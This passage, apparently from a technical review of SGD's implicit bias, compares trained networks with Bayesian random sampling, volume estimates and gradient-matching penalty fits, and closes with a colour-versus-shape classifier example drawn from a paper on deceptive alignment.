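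Estimates of $\lambda$ need care. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the sampler had to be tuned for numerical stability, with step sizes ranging from 0.00001 to 0.003 across experiments. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), the sampler can need many epochs to settle. The definition of $\lambda$ also assumes that the weights are at a local minimum, which is often not true in the middle of training.

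*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies the theory under a weaker assumption. It treats the neighbourhood of each point that training visits as a small Bayesian model, and uses that model's posterior to study the network at solutions SGD has already found. Even a perfect estimate of $\lambda$ at those solutions would not show how often SGD reaches them compared with the alternatives, which is what the Bayesian proposal predicts.

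## Experiments that compare SGD with random sampling

Researchers can test whether SGD reaches each function about as often as the Bayesian posterior predicts by training the same network many times from different random starts, recording which function each run ends at, and comparing the frequencies with those of random weights that happen to fit the same data. Random weights almost never fit a realistic training set, so researchers have had to approximate the random sampling, shrink the problem or estimate volumes indirectly, and their results disagree.

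### Counting the functions that training finds

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained between 10,000 and 1,000,000 networks per setting. In their main experiment, a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned to separate even from odd MNIST digits, using 10,000 training images. Each run stopped at the first epoch without training errors. They recorded the labels the network gave 100 test images and treated this string of labels as the function it had learned. There are $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible strings.

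For the random sampling, they used a Gaussian process, which describes the outputs of an infinitely wide random network. With the square loss and targets of $1$ and $-1$, there is a formula for conditioning the Gaussian process on the training labels, and one can sample from the result. They drew a million samples, kept the sign of each output, and counted how often each string of signs occurred.

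The average test error was 1.61% for the Gaussian process and 1.88% for SGD. The two samples shared 913 strings, which made up 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. A few tens of strings accounted for 90% of each sample. A shared string's frequencies in the two samples typically differed by less than a factor of ten, which is close agreement given that the average string has a probability of $10^{-30}$.

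The agreement is less surprising than this scale suggests, because any two accurate classifiers concentrate on strings with few errors, and only about one string in $10^{25}$ has three errors or fewer. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are roughly independent, so the probability of a string is close to a product of one factor per image. Much of the agreement therefore comes from both methods misclassifying the same images at similar rates. This is still informative, because a learner with a different bias could be just as accurate but misclassify different images.

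They found similar agreement for convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing), for a recurrent network trained on 45,000 film reviews, and for a small network trained on 301 examples of ionosphere data. The agreement also held for Adam and three other variants of SGD. On MNIST, it improved as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

The remaining differences matter in practice. With Adam and the cross-entropy loss, raising the batch size from 32 to 128 and then 512 raised the test error from 1.13% to 2.20% and then 2.67%. Quadrupling the learning rate at the largest batch size lowered it to 2.14%. With the square loss, larger batches lowered the error instead. The posterior doesn't depend on batch size or learning rate, so it can't predict any of these changes. Mingard and colleagues call them second-order effects, which is fair in comparison with the 50%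 error of a random string, but a practitioner would care about an error rate that more than doubles.

When Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels, the Gaussian process no longer closely matched the trained networks. On 50 test images, the average error was 5.8% for the Gaussian process and 13.4% for the trained networks. The strings of predicted labels that both methods found made up 99.3% of the Gaussian-process draws but only 24.3% of the training runs. Mingard and colleagues think the posterior has to be very strongly biased towards some functions to outweigh everything else that affects training, and this bias is weaker with noisy labels.

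The Gaussian process also leaves out any effects specific to finite networks. Training only the output weights of an infinitely wide network with the square loss would be linear regression on fixed random features, and it would match the posterior exactly. The networks in this experiment were fairly wide, so some of the agreement may come from being near a limit in which features hardly change during training. This can't be the whole explanation, since the neural tangent kernel, which describes the training of all layers in that limit, matched SGD less well, and the strings it produced covered only 65.8% of the SGD runs. A narrower network could still have a different posterior from the Gaussian process. Mingard and colleagues cite Wenzel and colleagues (2020), who found larger differences from SGD when they sampled finite Bayesian networks directly.

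### Guess and check

Guess and check draws weights at random and keeps only those that label every training example correctly, so it needs no such approximation. Chiang and colleagues (2022) used it to argue for the volume hypothesis, the claim that weights that generalise well fill most of the volume of weights that fit the data, so that SGD's own bias is secondary. Peleg and Hein (2024) report in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that Chiang and colleagues found guess and check generalised about as well as SGD among networks with similar normalised training losses.

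The procedure is exact but extremely slow. Random guessing of binary labels would fit 16 examples once in about 65,000 attempts and 32 examples once in about 4 billion. When Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison, they therefore used at most 32 training images from MNIST and 24 from CIFAR10, always with two classes.

In one experiment, they produced 2,000 small convolutional networks that separated the digits 0 and 7 after training on 16 images. When they drew the initial weights uniformly between $-1$ and $1$, as Chiang and colleagues had, the average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check. With a standard initialisation, which uses smaller weights in layers with more inputs, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network changes the size of the outputs but not the predicted class.

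The larger initial weights hurt SGD because they lead to very large outputs. When an example is classified correctly with a margin of 20, for instance, the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin is only about $2 \times 10^{-9}$. SGD therefore practically stops as soon as it fits the data, so it had hardly any time to show a bias in the original comparison with random sampling.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check. These networks already classified every training image correctly, yet further training raised their test accuracy in almost all cases. This is strong evidence that SGD has a bias of its own, at least with so few examples. Part of this bias comes from the loss function, since cross-entropy keeps falling as the margins grow, while guess and check accepts a network that classifies every example correctly even if the margins are small.

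Peleg and Hein also changed how networks of different widths are compared. Larger weights alone can lower the cross-entropy loss, so the outputs have to be normalised before losses are compared. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. But the Frobenius norm of an identity matrix is 2 for a 4-by-4 matrix and 10 for a 100-by-100 one, although neither stretches its input. Peleg and Hein instead divided by the largest gradient of the output with respect to the input, measured on the training and test images. Among guess-and-check networks with similar losses, accuracy rises with width under the first normalisation and falls under the second.

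Peleg and Hein based their main conclusions on average test accuracy because it needs no normalisation. Across a convolutional network, a fully connected network and a small residual network, widening generally improved SGD's accuracy but barely changed that of guess and check. Width also didn't change the probability that random weights fit the data. Adding layers lowered the accuracy of guess and check, and either lowered SGD's accuracy or failed to improve it. They attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture, though they don't claim that depth is harmful when there is more data.

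### What one can prove about width and depth

Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues proved in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) that guess and check can be worse than gradient descent. They studied matrix factorisation, using a few linear measurements of a low-rank matrix as training data. The test loss measures errors in directions that the training measurements don't determine.

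A two-by-two matrix shows why guess and check generalizes worse as width grows. Suppose $W$ is a product of two random matrices with $k$ hidden units between them, and we know three of its entries, $W_{11} = 1$, $W_{12} = 2$ and $W_{21} = 3$. If $k = 1$, then $W$ has rank one and the missing entry must be 6. As $k$ grows, every entry becomes a sum of many small random terms, and with suitable scaling the four entries approach independent normal variables. In that limit, the three known entries give no information about the fourth, so guess and check predicts it no better than drawing the weights without looking at the data.

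Alexander and colleagues prove this for any depth and for activations that satisfy $\sigma(-z) = -\sigma(z)$, such as tanh or no activation. With Gaussian weights, conditioning on a low training loss changes the probability of a low test loss by at most order $1/\sqrt{k}$. They contrast this with an earlier theorem that gradient descent reaches a low test loss at any width if the network has two linear layers, the random start is small enough and the measurements are sufficiently informative.

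The theorem doesn't imply that random sampling fails in every wide network. Each column of $W$ is the network's output on an input vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, and these vectors are perpendicular to each other. In the wide limit with such an activation, the outputs on perpendicular inputs are independent. Images usually aren't perpendicular as vectors, and the outputs of a random ReLU network are correlated even on perpendicular inputs. So the training labels can carry information about test images, as they did in the Gaussian-process experiments on MNIST.

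Depth has the opposite effect in this model. As more random square matrices are multiplied together, the largest singular value of the product outgrows the others exponentially, so the product is close to rank one when there are many factors. If the true matrix also has rank one, the prior is concentrated near matrices of the right rank. For linear networks with normalised Gaussian weights, Alexander and colleagues prove that the probability of a high test loss under guess and check falls like $1/d$ as the depth $d$ grows. Depth would presumably not help in this way if the true matrix had a higher rank. That may be one reason why Peleg and Hein found that depth hurt performance on images, where a deep network's prior may not suit the task.

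Both theorems contain unspecified constants, and the width theorem holds the tolerated training loss fixed as the width grows. In experiments with rank-one five-by-five matrices and 15 measurements, guess and check did get worse with width and better with depth. Gradient descent did well throughout, though less well with leaky ReLU units.

For ReLU networks there is also a positive result. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider weights drawn uniformly from all those in a bounded range that fit the data, in a network of width $W$ and depth $D$. If a smaller network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could explain the data, they prove that the error rate on new inputs is at most of order

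$$\frac{w\,d\,W D}{n},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. An error here means a prediction that misses the true value by more than a fixed tolerance.

The bound comes from counting the ways to embed the small network in the large one. In each layer, the small network uses $w$ of the $W$ units, and each of these has about $W$ incoming weights that must lie in a narrow range. The weights into the unused units can take almost any value. So only about $wW$ of the $W^2$ weights per layer are constrained, and the small network corresponds to a large volume of weights. The extra factor $d$ appears because small changes to the weights can have larger effects in a deeper network. Madhow and Wang credit the idea to Buzaglo and colleagues (2024), who studied weights with a discrete set of values.

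With $W = 1{,}000$, $D = 10$, $w = 10$ and $d = 3$, the numerator is 300,000. This is far smaller than the network's roughly ten million weights, but the bound would still be too large to guarantee anything for a training set the size of CIFAR10. A version for corrupted labels is weaker. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the bound is at least of order $W\varepsilon$, so for this network it guarantees nothing once more than about one label in a thousand is wrong.

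### Estimating volumes without guessing

The Wang-Landau algorithm, which comes from physics, estimates the volume of rare states without waiting for random draws to hit them. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, used it to estimate how much of a small network's weight space has each combination of training and test performance on a task of separating points on a spiral. Most of the volume at zero training error belonged to networks with very high test accuracy, and this accuracy rose with depth.

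*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to several tasks and to networks with up to a million parameters. It calls the logarithm of the volume the entropy. The published version (2026) reports that high-entropy networks generally did better on new data than networks trained by SGD and similar methods, especially narrow ones. In one example, the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) reports an even larger advantage in networks that show grokking. It attributes this to gradient-based training lowering the loss too quickly and trapping the weights in solutions that don't generalise.

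These results seem to contradict those of Peleg and Hein. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that the experiments favouring SGD used very few training examples and those favouring random sampling used many more, so they studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images with all ten classes. Guess and check is impractical here because random guessing among ten labels fits even 30 examples only once in $10^{30}$ attempts on average.

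Their networks have weights of $1$ or $-1$, so one can speak of the number $g(A,Q)$ of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$. Suppose a million settings fit the training data with 70% test accuracy and only ten do so with 90%. A plain random walk among them would almost never visit the ten. If instead the walk visits each setting with probability proportional to $1/g(A,Q)$, it spends equal time in both groups. The algorithm doesn't know $g$, but it can adjust an estimate until the coverage is even:

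1. Start with the same estimate of $g$ for every pair $(A,Q)$, and set a factor $f$ to $e \approx 2.718$.
2. Flip a few randomly chosen weights and compute the new accuracies $(A',Q')$.
3. Move to the new weights with probability $\min\big(1,\, g(A,Q)/g(A',Q')\big)$. Otherwise keep the old ones.
4. Multiply the estimate of $g$ at the current pair by $f$, which discourages further visits, and add one to the count of visits there.
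5. When even the least visited pair has about 80% of the average count, reset the counts and replace $f$ by $\sqrt f$. Stop when $f$ is very close to 1.

Pakman and colleagues ran four or six such walks at once, each in its own range of test accuracy. The ranges overlapped, which let the walks occasionally exchange weights and let the researchers join the estimates into a single curve. The networks had between 76,000 and 152,000 weights, and the slowest run took 645 hours.

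Among the settings that fit all the training data, $g$ falls so steeply on either side of its peak that a random draw almost certainly lands close to it. The accuracy at the peak is therefore what guess and check would achieve if one could run it. The table compares it with SGD, using a version of the Adam optimiser for binary weights. Each cell gives the test accuracy of random sampling, that of SGD, and SGD's lead in percentage points:

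| Data and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5, 55.9 (27.4) | 66.6, 78.3 (11.7) | 75.0, 81.7 (6.7) |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5, 46.2 (16.7) | 70.5, 77.0 (6.5) | 72.9, 80.0 (7.1) |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9, 58.0 (27.1) | 68.7, 83.6 (14.9) | 77.1, 87.3 (10.2) |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7, 56.3 (24.6) | 62.1, 69.4 (7.3) | 67.3, 75.7 (8.4) |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4, 49.9 (17.5) | 61.5, 67.6 (6.1) | 65.6, 72.4 (6.8) |
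| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4, 59.0 (25.6) | 62.0, 76.9 (14.9) | 68.1, 79.8 (11.7) |

SGD's lead shrank in all six rows between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600 it grew in three of them, but by at most 1.1 points, well within the variation between runs. The figures also roughly indicate how much of the bias comes from the architecture. For the base network on MNIST, random sampling beat chance by 18.5 points with 30 examples, compared with 45.9 for SGD, and by 65 points with 600 examples, compared with 71.7 for SGD.

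On MNIST, full-batch gradient descent was more accurate than SGD, and its error rate fell proportionally faster than that of random sampling as the training set grew. For the base network, random sampling made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent with 30 examples (71.5% against 41.3%) and 2.2 times as many with 600 (25.0% against 11.5%). The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST, but it fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. A gap in percentage points tends to shrink as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so the table doesn't show whether gradient descent becomes less important with more data.

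Dataset size could plausibly explain the conflicting results, and is consistent with the closer match that Mingard and colleagues saw with more training images. But even with 600 examples, SGD did much better than random sampling in every row, whereas Yang and colleagues report that random sampling usually wins. The two groups used different kinds of weights as well as different amounts of data, and Pakman and colleagues caution that binary networks differ from typical continuous ones. Nobody has yet tested a single continuous network on datasets ranging from the small sizes at which SGD wins to the large sizes at which it is supposed to lose.

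The evidence on width is also mixed. Random sampling did slightly better with the wider binary network in five of the six comparisons. Increasing the width made no difference to guess and check in most of Peleg and Hein's experiments, but made it fail in the matrix model. The effect of width on random sampling probably depends on the architecture, the prior over weights and the task.

### The volume around one trained network

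Even Wang-Landau sampling is infeasible for a language model. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose ask the narrower question of how likely a random draw is to land near one particular trained network. They count a network as near if moving the weights to it in a straight line from the trained network never changes the predicted probabilities by more than 0.01 nats of KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

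One can estimate the volume of this neighbourhood by picking random directions and measuring how far the weights can move in each. With $N$ weights, the volume under a uniform prior is proportional to the average of the $N$-th power of this distance. For $N$ = 31 million, a direction in which the weights can move 1% further than in another contributes about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much. The directions with the largest distances therefore account for nearly all the volume, and a random sample will usually miss them. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, using curvature estimates that the Adam optimiser already computes.

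For Pythia 31M, a small language model, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that a draw from the initialisation distribution has a one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$ chance of landing in the neighbourhood. That is nearly 12 decimal digits per weight, more than the seven or so that single-precision arithmetic carries. Either the estimate is still much too low, or training has made many weights far larger than typical initial ones, which is very improbable under a Gaussian prior. Scherlis and Belrose acknowledge they don't know how close their estimates are to the truth.

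Comparisons of volume between networks may be more reliable than the absolute values. The researchers trained two copies of a convolutional network with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10, adding a term to one copy's loss that encouraged mistakes on held-out images. This "poisoned" network fit its training data but generalised worse, and it ended with the smaller volume. For much of training, however, it had the larger volume, and the order reversed only at around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit.

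The final volumes fit the volume hypothesis, but they don't test its claim about SGD, because the poisoned network was trained with a different loss function. A test would need to measure how often SGD reaches each kind of solution under the same loss. Scherlis and Belrose suggest measuring the volume of starting points that lead to a given behaviour, which is almost exactly the probability that SGD produces it. They think SGD probably does not sample from the posterior in detail, since its noise is stronger in steep directions. They find it more plausible that the probability of ending in a whole low-loss region is proportional to that region's prior volume.

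### Equal accuracy and individual runs

Most of these experiments compare average test accuracies, but two procedures can have the same average accuracy and produce different networks. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) gives an example from modular arithmetic. Networks sampled according to entropy and networks trained with AdamW both generalised well on the original task. After both had memorised additional noisy data, the sampled networks kept a test accuracy of about 95% on the original task, while the trained networks fell to about 75%. The sampled networks' weight matrices also had a higher effective rank, both before and after the networks memorised the noisy data.

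Pakman and colleagues raise a more basic objection to explaining generalisation by volume. Whether a network generalises well depends on the test inputs and labels, so the volume of good solutions depends on them as well as on the architecture and training set. They prefer to start from the bias of random weights toward simple functions, and treat the large volume of good solutions as a consequence of that bias when the target function is also simple.

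Sampling experiments also can't predict where an individual run will end. In linear regression, random sampling and gradient descent give the same distribution of exact fits, but predicting a run's endpoint still requires its starting weights and the nearest-solution formula.

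## Measuring the bias of ordinary training runs

For a network of practical size, nobody can solve the training equations, and random sampling is usually impractical too. Researchers can still measure the bias of ordinary training runs by estimating a penalty from the trained weights, or by removing one part of training, such as minibatch noise, and seeing whether the result changes.

### Estimating a penalty from trained weights

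Rudoler and colleagues estimate penalties by gradient matching. They assume that the trained weights $\hat w$ minimise $L + R$ for some unknown penalty $R$, although the training code contains only $L$. At a minimum the two gradients must cancel:

$$\nabla R(\hat w) = -\nabla L(\hat w).$$

One can compute the right-hand side directly, and it has one component per weight, so a network with a million weights supplies a million equations. The researcher chooses a family of candidate penalties, $R = \lambda_1R_1 + \dots + \lambda_rR_r$, and finds the coefficients that minimise

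$$\Big\|\sum_k \lambda_k\nabla R_k(\hat w) + \nabla L(\hat w)\Big\|^2 .$$

This is ordinary linear regression, with the network's weights playing the part of data points.

Ridge regression, which is linear regression with an explicit penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w\|^2$, shows how this works. Take the single data point $x = (1,2)$, $y = 5$ with $\lambda = 1$. The ridge solution is $\hat w = (\frac56, \frac53)$. It predicts $\frac{25}{6}$, which is $\frac56$ too low, so $-\nabla L(\hat w) = \frac56(1,2) = (\frac56,\frac53)$. The gradient of the penalty is $\lambda\hat w$, and setting the two equal gives $\lambda = 1$ from either weight alone. Someone with only the data and the trained weights could therefore recover the penalty.

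Stopping gradient descent early has a similar effect, although no penalty appears in the loss. With $\eta = 0.1$ and a start at zero, each step halves the error on this data point. After $t$ steps the weights are $(1-2^{-t})(1,2)$ and the negative gradient is $5\cdot2^{-t}(1,2)$, so gradient matching gives

$$\hat\lambda_t = \frac{5}{2^t-1}.$$

Stopping after one step gives exactly the weights that ridge regression gives with $\lambda = 5$. The matching $\lambda$ falls to 1.67 after two steps and 0.005 after ten.

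Matching gradients at the endpoint cannot be used to detect a preference among interpolating solutions. At an exact fit the loss gradient is zero, so the same formula gives an estimated coefficient of zero. Gradient descent from $(0,0)$ and from $(3,-1)$ ends at different exact fits, but the estimate is zero for both.

Detecting such a preference requires looking at the path. Rudoler and colleagues have a version of the method that compares actual updates with those of a reference procedure that lacks the bias. They used it to recover Barrett and Dherin's correction for finite steps, with gradient flow as the reference. They computed the flow with an accurate numerical solver, because a gradient descent step is exactly $-\eta\nabla L$ and comparing it with that expression would show no deviation.

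### Recovering penalties that are already known

Rudoler and colleagues began with networks trained with explicit penalties on both the absolute values and the squares of the weights. The networks had one hidden layer of 200 ReLU units, and the researchers tried 36 combinations of penalty strengths on ten synthetic datasets each. The estimates were accurate for penalties of intermediate strength. Very weak penalties hardly affected training, so there was little to measure. Very strong penalties pushed most weights close to zero, where the two penalties had the same shape because the researchers had to smooth the absolute value into a quadratic below 0.001.

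Early stopping was a harder test. For linear regression, Ali and colleagues (2019) proved that stopping after $t$ steps is equivalent to adding a penalty $w^\top\Lambda^{(t)}w$, where the matrix $\Lambda^{(t)}$ depends on the inputs and shrinks as training continues. With ten coefficients, this matrix has 55 free entries, but one training run gives only ten equations. Rudoler and colleagues combined ten runs that used the same inputs with different labels and recovered the matrix exactly.

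In practice there is usually only one dataset, and resampling its examples to create extra runs worked much less well. The estimated matrix was further from the correct one than a matrix of zeros would be, unless the label noise was about twice as large as the typical true coefficient.

They also fitted a diagonal matrix to a single run. Although this matrix differed from the correct one, minimising the loss plus the penalty it defines gave exactly the early-stopped weights. Reproducing the weights is therefore not enough to identify the penalty.

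The reverse problem also occurs, since a penalty can match the gradient perfectly and still fail to reproduce the weights. After one step on the single data point, the weights are $(0.5, 1)$ and the negative gradient is $(2.5, 5)$. The penalties

$$\tfrac52\|w\|^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12(w_1+2w_2)^2$$

both have the gradient $(2.5, 5)$ at that point. If we retrain with $\frac52\|w\|^2$ in the loss, we return to $(0.5,1)$ from any start. With $\frac12(w_1+2w_2)^2$ instead, every point on the line $w_1+2w_2 = 2.5$ is a minimum, and the endpoint depends on the start. Rudoler and colleagues prove that retraining recovers the original weights if $L + R$ is strongly convex. For a neural network they can guarantee only that $\hat w$ is an isolated minimum, provided that $L + R$ curves upward in every direction there, so retraining has to end up nearby for other reasons.

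### Dropout

Dropout switches off randomly chosen hidden units at each training step. In linear models it acts like a ridge penalty whose strength adapts to the data, but for deep networks there is no comparable formula, so an estimate would be useful. Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 ReLU classifiers on MNIST with dropout rates between 0 and 50%, and fitted the penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ to each. They measured the quality of the fit by

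$$R^2_{\text{grad}} = 1 - \frac{\|\nabla L(\hat w) + \nabla R(\hat w)\|^2}{\|\nabla L(\hat w)\|^2},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the penalty explains nothing.

In the narrower networks the fitted coefficient rose at high dropout rates, as one might expect of a stronger regulariser, but $R^2_{\text{grad}}$ was low. The coefficient was also positive in every network, including those trained without dropout. This is to be expected, because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the weights grow, even after a perfect fit. The negative gradient then points partly along the weights, which looks like the effect of a ridge penalty even when there is none.

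Retraining confirmed that the fitted penalty was a poor substitute for dropout. Rudoler and colleagues retrained ten networks, originally trained with 30% dropout, from the same initial weights, using each network's fitted penalty instead of dropout. The median test accuracy was 98.345% with dropout, 97.86% with neither dropout nor a penalty, and 97.85% with the fitted penalty. The penalty's coefficients were around $10^{-9}$, too small to have much effect.

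All these networks classified every training image correctly, yet the retrained ones disagreed with the dropout networks on a median of 1.655% of the test images. Dropout therefore influenced which classifier training produced, and a scalar ridge penalty fitted at the endpoint did not capture that influence.

A different family of penalties might do better, but the researcher has to guess which one. Regression also can't separate candidate penalties whose gradients are nearly parallel at the trained weights. Rudoler and colleagues add that, even with a good fit, attributing a penalty to one component of training requires runs without that component.

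### Training without minibatch noise

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed minibatch noise from the training of image classifiers. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and computed every gradient from all 50,000 images. With the settings that worked well for SGD, accuracy fell by 20 points. They then changed the procedure one step at a time:

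| Training procedure | Updates | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, minibatches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same number of epochs | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many epochs, new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, step size doubled | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Gradient penalty on smaller blocks | 3,000 | 95.68% |

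Gradient clipping shortens any update whose gradient is too large. The gradient penalty explicitly adds to the loss the correction that Smith and colleagues derived for shuffled minibatches. Geiping and colleagues computed the penalty on blocks of 128 images, and later 32, that stayed the same throughout training, so it introduced no randomness.

More updates and clipping closed 18.4 points of the 20.3-point gap. Most of the gap therefore arose because full-batch training had made too little progress in 300 unstable steps, rather than from a bias toward some good solutions over others. After clipping, full-batch training reached a training loss similar to SGD's, but its error on new images was still about 6%, compared with about 4% for SGD. This remaining gap is better evidence of implicit bias, because the two procedures fit the training data about equally well. The gradient penalty closed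 nearly all of it, while doubling the step size without the penalty slightly lowered the accuracy, to 93.75%. Adding the penalty to SGD changed little, as one would expect if SGD already had this bias.

These runs still used random crops and flips of the images. To remove that randomness too, Geiping and colleagues generated ten altered copies of each image in advance and trained on the enlarged dataset. Full-batch training reached 95.11% in a single run, and SGD reached 95.20% on the same images. Without any altered images, full-batch training reached 89.17%. SGD reached 84.32% with its usual settings and 90.07% after further tuning.

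The experiments show that a network can generalise well on CIFAR-10 without gradient noise. They don't rule out an effect of noise, because the explicit penalty replaces part of the effect of minibatches. The two procedures may also find different functions, since two classifiers with 95.7% accuracy could disagree on up to 8.6% of images.

Later results on repeated passes over the data are mixed. In the binary-weight networks of Pakman and colleagues, full-batch gradient descent was more accurate than SGD on MNIST, without any added gradient penalty. But Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), cited by Corlouer and colleagues, found that noise combined with large steps favours sparser solutions in nonlinear networks. Whether noise helps probably depends on the step size and the task as much as on the batch size.

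### When the network sees each example once

All the experiments on CIFAR-10 reuse the same images for hundreds of epochs. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared this with training in which every example is new. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-5m, a set of five million synthetic images that resemble CIFAR-10. They also trained GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, on web text from the C4 dataset. For the multi-epoch runs, they used only 50,000 of the images and about 100 million tokens of the text. For a larger image classifier trained on ImageNet, they used ten passes over randomly altered images in place of a single pass.

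One experiment compared batch sizes after equal numbers of updates. When training reused the same examples, large batches lowered the test loss faster at the beginning, but small batches eventually reached a lower loss. When the examples were always new, large batches were better throughout. Small batches were still more efficient per example because they allow more updates from the same amount of data, but this advantage concerns the amount of computation rather than the solution that training reaches.

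A lower loss with large batches could still mean that small batches lead to a different and worse kind of solution. Vyas and colleagues tested this by changing the batch size partway through training. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences for the first 2,880 of its 4,800 updates, then with batches of 512. The loss dropped sharply and then followed the curve of a network trained with batches of 512 from the start, delayed by some number of updates. The ResNet behaved the same way, but without the delay. One would expect the curves to stay apart if the noise had led training into a different region.

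Equal losses don't imply equal predictions, so Vyas and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences. For example, predictions of $(0.7, 0.3)$ and $(0.6, 0.4)$ are 0.1 apart. After increasing the batch size during training, they compared the network, at the same loss, with one trained with large batches throughout. The average distance between the two was almost the same as the distance between two large-batch networks with different random seeds. The result also held for the ResNet when all the runs started from the same initial weights.

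Early noise therefore had no detectable effect on the average predictions beyond the ordinary variation between runs. Individual runs still learned different functions. The low-noise runs still had some gradient noise, because they used batches of 512 rather than the exact gradient. The step size stayed fixed, so the experiments provide little evidence about the biases of large steps.

Vyas and colleagues found that a small amount of weight decay lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m even in a single pass, where every example is new and overfitting isn't a concern. A preference for some weights over others can therefore still matter in that setting, which makes it informative that minibatch noise did not supply a useful one.

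Developers of current large language models often make few passes over most of the data and mostly use variants of Adam, or Muon, instead of plain SGD. Much of the theory of implicit bias is about which interpolating solution training selects. That may be the wrong question for these models, because a network that keeps receiving new text never has a fixed set of examples to fit exactly. The preceding words also often don't determine the next one, so even the best possible model has a loss well above zero.

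The loss on a new batch is an unbiased estimate of the expected loss, so no implicit bias is needed to explain why the two agree. Implicit bias could still determine which network training produces among those that have the same expected loss but behave differently on rare or unfamiliar inputs. The interpolation picture may also remain useful for fine-tuning, where developers make several passes over a small dataset.

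### Different optimisers

The noise experiments do not show whether changing the optimiser itself changes the solution. Theory suggests it can, since Adam and Muon maximise different margins even in linear classification. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers judge optimisers too much by speed and should choose them partly for the solutions they find.

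Pascanu and colleagues' main example is Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others, which Adam does not. Plain gradient descent treats each weight separately. If several weights could correct the same error, it moves all of them, overshoots and has to move back. They expect these unnecessary movements to spread what the network learns over more dimensions than it needs.

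In one experiment, small networks with one hidden layer learned three versions of MNIST in succession, each with the pixels rearranged differently. From the same initial weights, Shampoo produced hidden representations with a lower effective rank than SGD or AdamW did, and the networks trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier tasks. In a second experiment, networks learned the digits two classes at a time. All of them got worse at the earlier classes, but the decline was much sharper with Adam than with Shampoo, and lowering Adam's step size didn't help.

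These differences would matter to anyone who trains a network further. But Pascanu and colleagues tuned each optimiser separately and stopped training on each task according to test error, so the networks may not have had the same training loss. Pascanu and colleagues also used tiny networks, and they present their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a systematic comparison.

They also cite work in which Fort and colleagues found that an explicit penalty without gradients can't easily replace the optimiser's regularising effect. This is compatible with Geiping and colleagues' success with a penalty made of squared gradients. If Fort's finding holds more generally, a formula for an optimiser's bias would have to include the gradients of the loss, and a simple function of the weights would not be enough.

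*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares SGD with L-BFGS-GSS, a version of a classical method that estimates curvature from past gradients. SGD found solutions that generalised better than those found by L-BFGS-GSS and lay in flatter regions with lower barriers between them. The difference in generalisation shows that the two methods learned different functions. The difference in sharpness is weaker evidence of this, since networks that compute the same function can differ in sharpness.

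None of these comparisons shows whether Adam and Muon lead a large language model to different solutions at equal loss. One could test this with the method of Vyas and colleagues, by training several models with each optimiser to the same loss and checking whether the predictions of an Adam model and a Muon model differ more than those of two Adam models with different seeds. The test would need to include unfamiliar inputs, because models with the same average loss on ordinary text may differ mainly on text unlike it.

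## What a formula would predict about the solutions a network learns

A correct formula for SGD's inductive bias could help predict a network's accuracy on new data like its training data, its behaviour on inputs unlike that data, or the internal computation that produces the behaviour. These predictions differ in difficulty, and a formula can provide one without the others.

### A classifier that can use colour or shape

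Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes an example he credits to Ajeya Cotra. Every blue object in a training set has one shape and every red object has another, so a classifier can separate them by colour or by shape. If the test set swaps the colours, the two rules give opposite answers. Hubinger reports that networks always classify by colour.

A linear model shows what we need to know to predict this. The model represents each object as $x = (2c, s)$, where $c$ is $1$ for blue and $-1$ for red, and $s$ is $1$ for a square and $-1$ for a circle. The training set contains only blue squares, labelled $1$, and red circles, labelled $-1$, so weights that fit the data exactly satisfy $2w_1 + w_2 = 1$. Gradient descent on the ordinary linear model, starting from zero, ends at $(0.4, 0.2)$. A diagonal network with tiny initial weights ends close to $(0.5, 0)$.

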